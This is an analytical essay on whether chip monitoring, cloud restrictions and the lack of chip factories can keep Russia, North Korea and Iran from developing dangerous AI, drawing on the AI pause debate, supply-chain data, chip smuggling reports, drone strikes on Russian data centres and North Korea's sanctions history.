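# Rogue and Non-Frontier States: Can Chip Monitoring, Cloud Restrictions and the Lack of Chip Factories Keep Them from Dangerous AI?

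## The argument that states without chip factories can wait

Most plans for limiting dangerous AI work through computing hardware. Developers train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate almost every step of making those chips. Iran, North Korea and Russia, which dominate none of these steps, are the usual examples of what some writers call rogue states, meaning governments under heavy sanctions that nobody expects to keep to an agreement on AI. Some advocates of an international halt to advanced AI conclude that dealing with these states can wait. They argue that if the leading countries stop and keep control of the hardware, the others will stay too far behind to matter for a long time.

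David Manheim, a policy researcher and forecaster, gives a short version of this argument in *What's in a Pause?* (2023). It was posted on 16 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, as one of the first posts in the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series on the costs and benefits of pausing or slowing some kinds of AI progress. Manheim wanted a multilateral agreement rather than an immediate pause, which he thought nobody could yet monitor or enforce. As a first step, every country would pass a law that from 2025 banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, unless an international body had reviewed it. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), compares Manheim's proposed agency to the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small systems and close scrutiny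 of new frontier models.

In the comments a reader asked how such rules could bind Iran, North Korea and Russia, which might build their own fabs, meaning factories that make chips on silicon wafers. The reader mentioned the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a possible model and saw two dangers in it. An attack might miss the one project that mattered, a "black ball" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Or it might set off a nuclear, chemical or biological war. Manheim replied that these were difficult problems, "but thankfully not the ones we need to deal with immediately". The reply rests on six premises:

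1. None of the three states is a chip producer.
2. None is close to the state of the art in machine learning, the set of methods behind current AI.
3. Monitoring can begin with the manufacturers, on the chips themselves.
4. Governments can restrict cloud computing, so that a state without chips cannot simply rent them.
5. Export controls kept Iran and North Korea from nuclear weapons for decades, so such controls are useful.
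6. A global moratorium weakens the motive to race, because a state has less need of advanced AI for the balance of power if its rivals do not have it either.

Manheim therefore saw little chance that the three states would accelerate their AI development, and thought that with a moratorium everywhere else, the harder questions could be put off for the rest of the decade and perhaps the next one too.

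In the same reply, he cautioned that even a permanent moratorium would not permanently solve the spread of a dangerous technology. As with nuclear weapons, governments can make violations very expensive and delay them for a long time. But if safety research stalls, and people still believe that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) with the wrong aims could end humanity, governments will have to keep asking how strong sanctions and enforcement need to be. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how long each barrier can delay these states.

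### Where the argument can give way

A government can get computing power by making chips, buying them or renting them. Manheim's claims about production, manufacturers and clouds each address one of these routes, so all three must hold; a state with no fabs can still get chips through a good smuggling network. The reply does not address the possibility that a state may need less computing power. If someone publishes a trained model, or if training takes less computing power every year, a state that is far behind may reach a dangerous capability with the hardware it already has. A moratorium makes this worse in one respect, because once the leaders stop advancing, every year of work elsewhere narrows the gap.

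Manheim's argument was conditional on chip monitoring and cloud restrictions, and neither was in place when Manheim wrote it. Lukas Gloor, another commenter under Manheim's post, was enthusiastic about tamper-proof mechanisms on chips that could report their location or past activity, or shut them down remotely. But Gloor added that no tamper-proof version existed and that widespread use was several years away even in the best case. Gloor also thought that software progress mattered more to the pace of AI than growth in computing power did. If very advanced AI depends mostly on new algorithms, restrictions on hardware are much less effective.

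The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, later made the fullest version of the same argument. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would build a coalition around the United States and China. MIRI argues that this coalition could hold back countries that never join because it would control the chips, the chip factories and the cloud services. MIRI worries more than Manheim about these countries' motives. A state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may decide to "dash for the finish line", and other states with chips of their own may then abandon the agreement and join the race. A halt would thus relieve a hostile government of the need to keep up with a rival, but it would also increase the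 reward for continuing alone. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could, in the extreme case, cancel the coalition's hardware advantage. It expects this to take a state with little computing power many years, but offers no calculation for that estimate.

Manheim later became more doubtful about hardware controls. His forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* is mainly about American industrial policy and competition with China, but its reasoning applies to any embargo. He argues that chips go where they earn the most, that a ban works like a large tax, and that people will smuggle chips as long as doing so is hugely profitable. He expects location checks on chips to be only partly effective, and he added in the discussion that buyers under embargo can lease chips through proxies. One commenter objected that controls do not have to stop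 every chip, since OpenAI could buy a million of Nvidia's GB300 chips and neither China nor Russia could come close. After an exchange with another commenter, Erich Grunewald, Manheim added a note to the post accepting that export controls probably do matter, even if policy on where to build fabs does not.

These positions are closer than they look. A tax of this kind is a nuisance to someone who wants a few thousand chips and close to prohibitive for someone who wants a million. How many a rogue state would need depends on how much computing power a dangerous system takes, and that amount has been changing.

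### Chips, training and clouds

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. This multiplication makes up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly adjusting those parameters against an enormous amount of data, which for a leading model keeps many thousands of linked chips busy for weeks or months. Running the model means using the finished parameters to produce answers. This takes a small fraction of the hardware for any one user, although a company with many millions of users needs huge numbers of chips. A state that starts late therefore needs a big cluster to train a new leading model, but it may need only a few servers to run one that someone else has trained and published.

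People give the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its theoretical peak. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

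With one thousand chips, the same run would take 1,000 days. In theory, then, a shortage of chips only causes a delay. In practice, a run of nearly three years makes little sense, since better methods and better chips would overtake it before it finished.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by comparing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100. By this measure, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that all the AI computing capacity sold up to about the end of 2025 equals more than 15 million H100s. Most of the chips already sold lack the kind of monitoring Manheim had in mind.

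A fab makes chips by printing circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer in layers. Each generation of this process is called a node and is named in nanometres. The number once referred to the size of a feature on the chip and is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means newer technology, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per operation. An old fab is a poor but usable substitute for a new one, because its chips can do the same arithmetic, only more slowly and with more power. Their owner therefore needs many more chips, and more cables and electricity to make them work together.

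Cloud providers own data centres and rent out time on their chips over a network, so a customer may be on another continent. Customers who rent chips can train or run whatever they like, while those who use a finished model through a provider's website or programming interface get only its answers. A rule on clouds has to specify which of these uses it covers. Such a rule is plausible because a few companies own most of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The other 29 percent is several million H100-equivalents, some of which belong to Chinese companies.

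Gloor's comment explains why governments try to control hardware. Computing power can be counted, a seller can refuse to supply it, and two users cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Software has none of these properties. The idea predates the current AI boom. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argued that regulating chip fabs worldwide could delay the computer emulation of human brains, because leading fabs are expensive, few and easy for a state to attack.

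### The supply chain from design to server

The table follows an AI chip from design to data centre. The shares for design come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, those for contract chip-making from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and those for memory from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The figures for lithography and the most advanced processors come from the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

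| Step | Who dominates | Share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% of the computing power these five shipped, Q4 2025 | United States (Huawei: China) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced processors; 72.5% of all contract chip-making, ahead of Samsung (5.9%) and SMIC (5.4%), Q2 2026 | Taiwan (Samsung: South Korea; SMIC: China) |
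| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026 | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Largest supplier for AI chips | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Spread over many firms | Mostly Taiwan, with plants in several countries |

Chip designers produce files and don't need a fab; Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all pay other companies to make their chips. MIRI and *If Anyone Builds It* both attribute the vast majority of designs to Nvidia or American firms. American firms still account for the vast majority, but Nvidia's share is now about two thirds because Google ships so many of its own chips. A monitoring scheme that covered only Nvidia would therefore miss about a third of the computing power.

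To print the finest patterns, a fab needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes them, and only the German firm Carl Zeiss makes mirrors precise enough for them. According to *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay on how to enforce a pause, ASML builds about 60 of the machines a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 and that its order book for 2027 and 2028 is practically full. Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that customers are already trying to secure machines for 2030. A sanctioned government could hardly join this queue through a front company, because ASML has only a few customers, knows them all, and has to install and service the machines.

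TSMC then makes the processor, the logic chip that does the arithmetic. The table gives two figures for the company because contract chip-making includes even cheap parts for televisions, and TSMC dominates advanced chips much more than the market as a whole. Most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. However, Samsung has won orders for some AI processors, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, according to *Foundry 2.0*, an overview from the market research firm IDC (Zeng, 2026). Samsung is therefore a second company to watch, and it is based in a country allied with the United States.

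A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Market share in HBM has shifted quickly, but only among the same three companies. In one year, SK Hynix's share fell from 64 to 50 percent, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent.

Packaging joins the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base with thousands of fine connections. An AI chip is easy to recognise at this stage because few other products combine so much HBM with circuits for multiplying matrices. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore suggests monitoring memory production, processor fabrication and all later steps, including packaging, testing and server assembly. It expects this to cause little disruption to the trade in phone chips and similar products.

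Few companies handle the chips until assemblers mount them in servers, but the hardware then passes to many distributors, resellers and data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors among the measures a halt would need, because authorities cannot inspect or shut down hardware they cannot find. A manufacturer can fairly easily count the chips that leave its factory, but after two or three resales it may not know who has them.

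### What it would take to build a fab

The reader who questioned Manheim was thinking of new fabs, but Manheim answered only that the three states have no chip production now. A better answer is that the supply chain is hard to reproduce. In the discussion under *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, Manheim noted that TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and took five years to produce chips there. TSMC is the most experienced chipmaker, had American government support, and could buy every machine it needed. It also started the plant on a process older than its best in Taiwan. A state under embargo would first have to build the machines itself, starting with their lasers and mirrors.

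*AI breakout time* notes that most parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. EUV machines have a single source, so on this point Manheim's case is stronger than the comparison with export controls on nuclear weapons suggests. In two other ways, the comparison makes the case look stronger than it is. Iran had no bomb when its limits began, while millions of AI chips are already in use. AI models also speed up work on their successors, whereas a bomb does not help anyone build the next one.

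An embargo also takes time to work. AI chips typically last only a few years before they fail or become too outdated to be worth running, so a state that cannot replace its chips slowly loses them. A chip factory, however, keeps producing for many years. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It* proposes stricter limits on chip-making equipment than on chips, even among treaty members, since a government might join, build up an industry and then leave.

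The following cases test the premises. Russia has working fabs on very old process nodes, so it shows what "not a chip producer" means in practice, and China shows how far a sanctioned state can get by trying to copy the whole chain. North Korea and Iran are the two halves of the nuclear precedent. Downloadable models and cheaper training bear on whether being behind in machine learning offers much protection. The Chip Security Act, an American bill on chip tracking, comes closest to monitoring from the manufacturer onward, and a US rule of November 2026 on remote use does part of what Manheim wanted from cloud restrictions. Kazakhstan, the Gulf states and the chip-making allies test his assumption that sellers and hosts outside the leading AI powers will cooperate. MIRI's draft treaty deals with motive and enforcement, including the reader's question about military force, which Manheim's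 reply left open.

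## Russia: old chip factories and a shortage of AI chips

Of the three states in Manheim's reply, Russia is the best equipped to develop AI. Two large Russian companies train their own language models. Russia also has chip factories, so Manheim's first premise, that none of the three is a chip producer, is wrong as stated. According to Shilov's *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool*, Mikron and Angstrem, both in Zelenograd on the edge of Moscow, make chips for customers on process nodes from 250 to 90 nanometres.

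These are old nodes. Intel's 2004 Pentium 4, a typical 90 nm processor, had 125 million transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. Matching one H100 would take hundreds of processors from Zelenograd, and a large training run needs thousands of H100s. The premise holds if "chip" means "AI chip", and that is enough for Manheim's argument. Whether it continues to hold depends on what Russia can build next.

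### What the factories can make

Russian chipmakers have depended on foreign lithography machines, and heise's *Chip production* cites Dutch press reports that they also imported obsolete ASML models from China. To reduce this dependence, the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) and the Belarusian firm Planar built a machine that prints 350 nm features on 200 mm wafers. www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* reported in April 2026 that ZNTC had started selling it. The machine prints coarser features than anything Mikron or Angstrem offers, so it will not improve Russian chips, but no Western government can withhold it. Shilov guesses that it will mainly serve as a step towards better machines.

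ZNTC plans to start producing its next machine, a 130 nm model, in 2027. It is also developing an electron-beam tool with 150 nm resolution. Such tools draw each pattern with a beam instead of projecting it all at once, which is normally too slow for mass production.

The table compares these plans with what chipmakers elsewhere have made on the same nodes. The current target for 2030 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, and the older targets come from Shilov.

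| Process node | Position in Russia | What chipmakers have made with it |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | Domestic lithography machine on sale | Microcontrollers, sensors, power and car chips; in the 1990s, Intel's Pentium MMX and the Nintendo 64's processor |
| 250–90 nm | In production at Mikron and Angstrem | Chips for weapons, industry and smart cards; PC processors up to about 2005 |
| 130 nm | Domestic machine planned from 2027 | PC processors of the early 2000s |
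| 65 nm | Current target for 2030 | PC processors of about 2006 |
| 28 nm | Earlier target for 2027 | Google's first AI processor, in use from 2015 |
| 14 nm | Earlier target for 2030 | Close to the node of Nvidia's V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 |

A country with working 28 nm fabs could make AI chips, though poor ones. In 2023, the Russian government expected to reach that node by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. The target for 2030 is now 65 nm, which Tom's Hardware puts at roughly 25 years behind the leading edge. The two targets may not be directly comparable, since the older one was for chip production and the newer one is for lithography. But a factory that cannot import its machines is limited to what domestic machines can make, and ZNTC's lithography projects stop at 130 nm. Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod announced work on 7 nm lithography in 2022, but heise considered this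 implausible at the time.

Angstrem is also deep in debt. In 2008, well before the sanctions, it guaranteed a loan of 815 million euros for a new fab that would have made processors, smart cards and electronic passports at 110 to 130 nm. The project failed, and the claims grew to 1.3 billion euros. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* puts the company's remaining debt to the state development corporation VEB.RF at 236.3 billion rubles ($3.21 billion). In 2025, Angstrem's profit from sales fell from 846.2 million rubles to 16.5 million, and it made a net loss of 206.8 million on revenue of 4.1 billion. In February 2026, a court approved a rescue plan that gives the company 18 months to cut costs, close unprofitable production lines and sell side businesses.

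That revenue comes to about $56 million a year, less than a third of the price of ASML's cheapest EUV machine. The rest of the industry is not much richer. In January 2026 Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two main AI developers, paid 27 billion rubles ($356 million) for 41.9 percent of Element, which produces roughly half of the country's microelectronics. That price values Element at about $850 million, enough to buy two to four EUV machines. Element also owns shares in Angstrem, so Sberbank now has an indirect stake in Russia's old fabs. Sberbank will not get AI chips from them, because Element concentrates on defence and industrial parts.

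Even Russia's armed forces cannot rely entirely on domestic chips. According to heise, researchers who examined misfired Russian cruise missiles found Texas Instruments signal processors made at 40 nm and finer. Export controls do not stop these small parts, which are cheap and have thousands of civilian uses. A missile needs only a few of them, whereas a training cluster needs thousands of chips of one expensive type.

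### GigaChat, YandexGPT and a lag of six to twelve months

The second premise, that none of the three states is close to the state of the art in machine learning, is harder to judge. Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex, share the Russian market. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, said on 9 October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones. Фещук (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, quotes Frolov calling the lag "not fatal" and blaming it mainly on poor access to advanced AI chips. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, had given the same estimate for Chinese models a few weeks earlier. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, cites a different Sberbank estimate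 of up to nine months behind the Chinese and American leaders.

All these figures come from Sberbank, which sells GigaChat. Gref said that "all estimates" agreed on six months but did not name any, and Frolov did not cite an independent benchmark. Frolov did say that Sberbank finds its models faster and more efficient than others of the same class, but a model can be more efficient than similar models and still be far weaker than the best American system. The claimed twelve-month lag is therefore best treated as the optimistic end of the range.

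If the claim is true, it is a problem for Manheim's argument. A country a year behind is fairly close to the state of the art, and if the leaders stopped, it might catch up in about a year. However, part of Russia's speed comes from following. Frolov said that being late lets Russian developers optimise their work and spend perhaps a hundredth of what others spend. This works because the leaders have already shown what is possible and, in many cases, how to do it. The lag therefore reflects how fast Sberbank can repeat other people's work, and is little evidence of how fast it could advance alone. If a moratorium also reduced the flow of published methods and models, the same twelve months of progress could take Russia much longer.

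In September 2026, both companies were much more pessimistic about the future than about the present. Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* reported that Gref feared the lag would persist. He reasoned that the winners in AI are now those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing power. On 29 September, he called the difficulty of buying modern graphics processors the biggest reason for Russia's lag and said that both Sberbank and Yandex suffered from it. Yandex's director of AI development said much the same that day at an information security conference, where participants expected the gap to widen, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*. An admission that the gap will grow deserves some weight, because the companies have good reason to tell customers that their models are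 nearly as good as anyone's, though they have an equally good reason to stress the shortage if they want the state's help with it.

All of Russia's training supercomputers date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story. Yandex's three (Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin) run on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Christofari Neo, the more advanced of Sberbank's two, uses the same chip. Before the invasion, Chervonenkis ranked 19th on the Top500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It now ranks 101st, and Christofari Neo ranks 167th. These ranks probably overstate Russia's standing, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and many of the largest private AI clusters are not on the list. In November 2026, President Vladimir Putin also named electricity and power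 grids as bottlenecks.

### How AI chips reach Russia

Russia's main supercomputers are old, but thousands of newer chips reached the country in 2024. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, used customs data from two trade-tracking firms to follow exports by Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company. Between April and August 2024, the company sent 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia. Specifications were available for 998 of them, and all of these contained H100s. The shipments were worth $300 million and went to two Russian trading companies, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*. Both the United States and the European Union restrict exports of these servers to Russia.

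AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the total at more than 8,000 AI chips, which is consistent with eight chips per server. That many H100s would take 125 days to complete the training run of 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP worked out earlier. GPT-4, which Manheim wanted to use as the worldwide limit, took around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to outside estimates. A single drug company may therefore have supplied enough hardware to exceed that limit, provided that one owner collected all the chips and linked them properly. There is no evidence that anyone did. The trade data trace the servers to the two trading companies but not to a data centre, and the buyers may have resold them in small lots.

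The shipment is about 1/1,900 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Smugglers can supply enough chips for a 2023-scale project, but not enough for Russia to keep up with the leading companies.

Imports through this channel have since fallen sharply. Russians call it parallel import, meaning that goods come in through third countries without the manufacturer's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from Kodik, a Russian technology company, on servers with graphics processors (GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100). Arrivals fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six. At eight chips per server, dozens of servers would be a few hundred chips a year. The true number may be higher, since this is one company's count of a trade that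 its participants try to hide. The fall also doesn't prove that enforcement has improved, because a worldwide shortage of Nvidia chips would also leave less for middlemen to divert.

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, told Reuters in October 2026 that equipment still reaches Russia by indirect routes and at a high price. He said the buyer must first find a seller who is not afraid of sanctions.

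China is the obvious alternative supplier. In May 2026, during Putin's visit to Beijing, Gref told Russian state television that Sberbank hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Bryanski reported for Reuters that the bank would have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's Ascend 950, which is China's best AI chip but still trails Nvidia's H200. Huawei cannot make enough for its Chinese customers, and ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of one version, the 950PR. Sberbank would need both the 950PR, which is mainly for running models, and the version for training, which Huawei did not expect to ship until the last quarter of 2026. A person familiar with Gref's talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

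Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said in June that Nvidia's control of CUDA was a worse problem than the supply of chips. CUDA is the software platform most AI developers use to program graphics processors, and it runs only on Nvidia's hardware. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt years of accumulated code, which is slow and costly, but most of the work has to be done only once.

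So far, Chinese demand has done at least as much as Western sanctions to keep Ascend chips out of Russia. If Huawei's output grows, or the Chinese government decides to give Sberbank priority, Russia could acquire a modern cluster without breaking any Chinese rule. During the same visit, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration calling for closer cooperation on AI. The Russian case shows how much MIRI's coalition would depend on China.

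### The drone strikes of October 2026

In October 2026, Ukraine attacked the computing power that Russia already had. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported that drones started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night of 7 October, and that the site stopped work completely. Sasovo housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. Drones hit Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga, the next night, and the one in Vladimir, which housed the supercomputer Galushkin, on the night of 10 October. Yandex had practised for losing one data centre, but it lost three in four days, including every site with a supercomputer. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported a further strike on 18 October, on a data centre of the social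 network VKontakte in St Petersburg.

On 14 October, Ukrainian drones also attacked a Sberbank data centre under construction in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. Sberbank planned to put some 120,000 servers there and to finish it in the first quarter of 2027. In 2024, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti had reported that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) describes photographs that suggest damage to the building. Sberbank confirmed the attack but said that all its services were working normally, which is plausible because the data centre was unfinished. It is unclear how long the strike will delay the supercomputer.

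Accounts of the damage to Yandex's supercomputers conflict. Four specialists who spoke to the Russian science publication T-invariant were convinced that it was serious, and Meduza republished their argument in *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). Because Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air, they argued, fans could have drawn in soot even where the flames never reached. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a densely wired circuit board. The specialists said that cleaning could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. On 26 October, Yandex said in a statement that all three machines were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places and that they would return to training language models. The statement is quoted in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian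 Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

The specialists based their account on the design of the buildings, and Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers and the Kremlin, so neither account is conclusive. Yandex conceded that the machines were not yet back online. The sites that drones hit in October made up roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November, Yandex had restored about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the other 3 percent. The newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

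The strikes are relevant to the forum reader's question to Manheim about military force. They show that cheap drones can shut down a country's best-known training machines in less than a week, because data centres are large and fragile, and even a light load of explosives can do lasting damage. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it did not have to worry about starting one. Yandex had also publicised the supercomputers that Ukraine hit. A secret cluster would be harder to find, which was the reader's first worry. And if Yandex's statement is true, a strike can close the building without destroying the chips, which the owner can then install somewhere less conspicuous.

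Russia's response to the strikes may matter more than the damage they caused. Its digital sovereignty policy had required companies to keep their data in Russia, which concentrated the targets. After the strikes, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services give permission. Sberbank and Yandex have not said whether they will. Kazakhstan is an obvious option, because Russian companies operate freely there and a large bank is ordering Nvidia's newest chips. The US rule of November 2026 on remote use is therefore relevant to Russia as well as to China.

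### The first two premises in the Russian case

Manheim's first premise needs only a small correction, because Russia does make chips. It makes no AI chips, however, and on its current plans it will not do so before the 2030s. Even if ZNTC delivered every machine on time, Russian fabs in 2030 would have the technology of about 2006. Manheim hoped to put off the harder questions for the rest of the decade, and I see no reason to doubt that this is possible as far as Russia's domestic production is concerned. If China gave or sold Russia chip-making equipment, that would change the forecast more than anything happening in Zelenograd.

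The second premise is shakier. Russia has competent developers who say they are within a year of the best models. Even if Sberbank's figure is wrong, these teams could use more computing power if they had it, and they say a shortage of chips is holding them back. This supports controlling hardware, but it also means that Russia's weakness in machine learning comes largely from the chip shortage and would shrink if the shortage eased, so it is not a separate safeguard. Keeping Russia from dangerous AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether other countries can stop it from buying chips and renting computing power, and in 2024 a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai was enough to get around the restrictions on buying.

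## North Korea: a weapons programme that sanctions did not stop

North Korea is the hardest case for Manheim's fifth premise, which is that export controls kept the country from getting nuclear weapons for decades. It is one of the poorest and most isolated countries, yet it has tested six nuclear devices. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeatedly voted for sanctions, but the programme continued. The table lists the programme's main steps and the responses to them.

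| Date | North Korea's step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all but five states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | |
| 1994 | Freezes its plutonium production under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States | Fuel oil, and a promise of two power reactors |
| December 2002 – January 2003 | Expels inspectors and announces that it is leaving the treaty | The Security Council imposes no sanctions |
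| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Resolution 1718: ban on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| May 2009 | Second test | Resolution 1874: cargo inspections, and a Panel of Experts to investigate violations |
| February 2013 | Third test | Resolution 2094: limits on banking and cash transfers |
| January and September 2016 | Fourth and fifth tests | Resolutions 2270 and 2321: no ties with North Korean banks, a cap on coal exports, a ban on scientific cooperation |
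| September 2017 | Sixth and largest test | Resolutions 2375 and 2397: limits on oil, a ban on selling the country machinery and electronics, and the return of its workers abroad by the end of 2019 |

North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, 20 years after it started up the Yongbyon reactor that made its first plutonium. Export controls explain only part of that delay, because the Agreed Framework kept the reactor shut for eight of those years, with inspectors on site. The test came less than four years after the deal collapsed. The Security Council adopted the main UN sanctions five days after the test, so they could not have prevented it. The sanctions that seriously hurt the economy date from 2016 and 2017, when the country had already tested at least four devices.

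Sanctions may have slowed what came next. *북한의 2025년 군사활동 평가* (양, 2025), an assessment from South Korea's Asan Institute, reports that North Korea has not proved that its newest intercontinental missile works and has failed to put up the four reconnaissance satellites it planned. It is hard to say how much of this is due to sanctions and how much to difficult engineering. Either way, North Korea is not about to give up its nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 30, 2026* (2026) notes that in February its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to talk to the United States only if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearisation.

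### How the programme got its supplies

North Korea has its own uranium ore, and it built the Yongbyon reactor itself, using an old design that runs on unenriched fuel. It relied on foreign suppliers mainly for things it could not make. Some knowingly helped, such as the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which supplied centrifuges for enriching uranium. Others sold ordinary industrial goods to a company that lied about who would use them. Sheth (2025), a US Army major, lists illicit trade networks, purchases of goods with both civilian and military uses, hacking and diplomacy among the ways round the sanctions.

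Front companies also handle the money. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* describes how covert representatives abroad sell North Korean natural resources and have the buyers pay a front company, which can then buy technology through its account in the normal banking system. Governments have made this harder. The number of countries known to host North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four in 2024, and by late 2025 only China and Russia were left. But bankers in those two countries alone handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars from 2023 to mid-2024.

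### The end of the UN panel

For 15 years, the Panel of Experts investigated sanctions violations and published the names of the ships, banks and companies involved. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and it closed soon afterwards. Russia was by then buying North Korean shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, and the panel's work covered those purchases. The sanctions are still in force, but the UN no longer has a body of specialists to investigate who breaks them.

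In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement outside the UN. It has reported on North Korea's arms trade with Russia and on North Korean hackers and overseas IT workers. It can use its members' intelligence, but it has no UN mandate and does not include China or Russia, so the two countries that matter most to North Korea's finances have no duty to answer its questions.

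An agreement on AI could fail in the same way. Russia voted for every resolution in the table, then changed course when it needed ammunition. MIRI's coalition would rest on the United States and China, and either might one day want something from a state it had promised to isolate.

### What North Korea has in AI

The best evidence on North Korean AI is its scientists' published papers. 38 North, a website on North Korea run by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, counted these in *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). It searched an international database for about 800 technical terms and found 161 papers with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023, against roughly 860,000 from China. North Korea ranked 145th out of 160 countries, near Togo. About 70 of its papers had Chinese co-authors despite the UN ban on scientific cooperation, though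 some of that work may have begun before the ban. The count leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, so it understates the amount of research.

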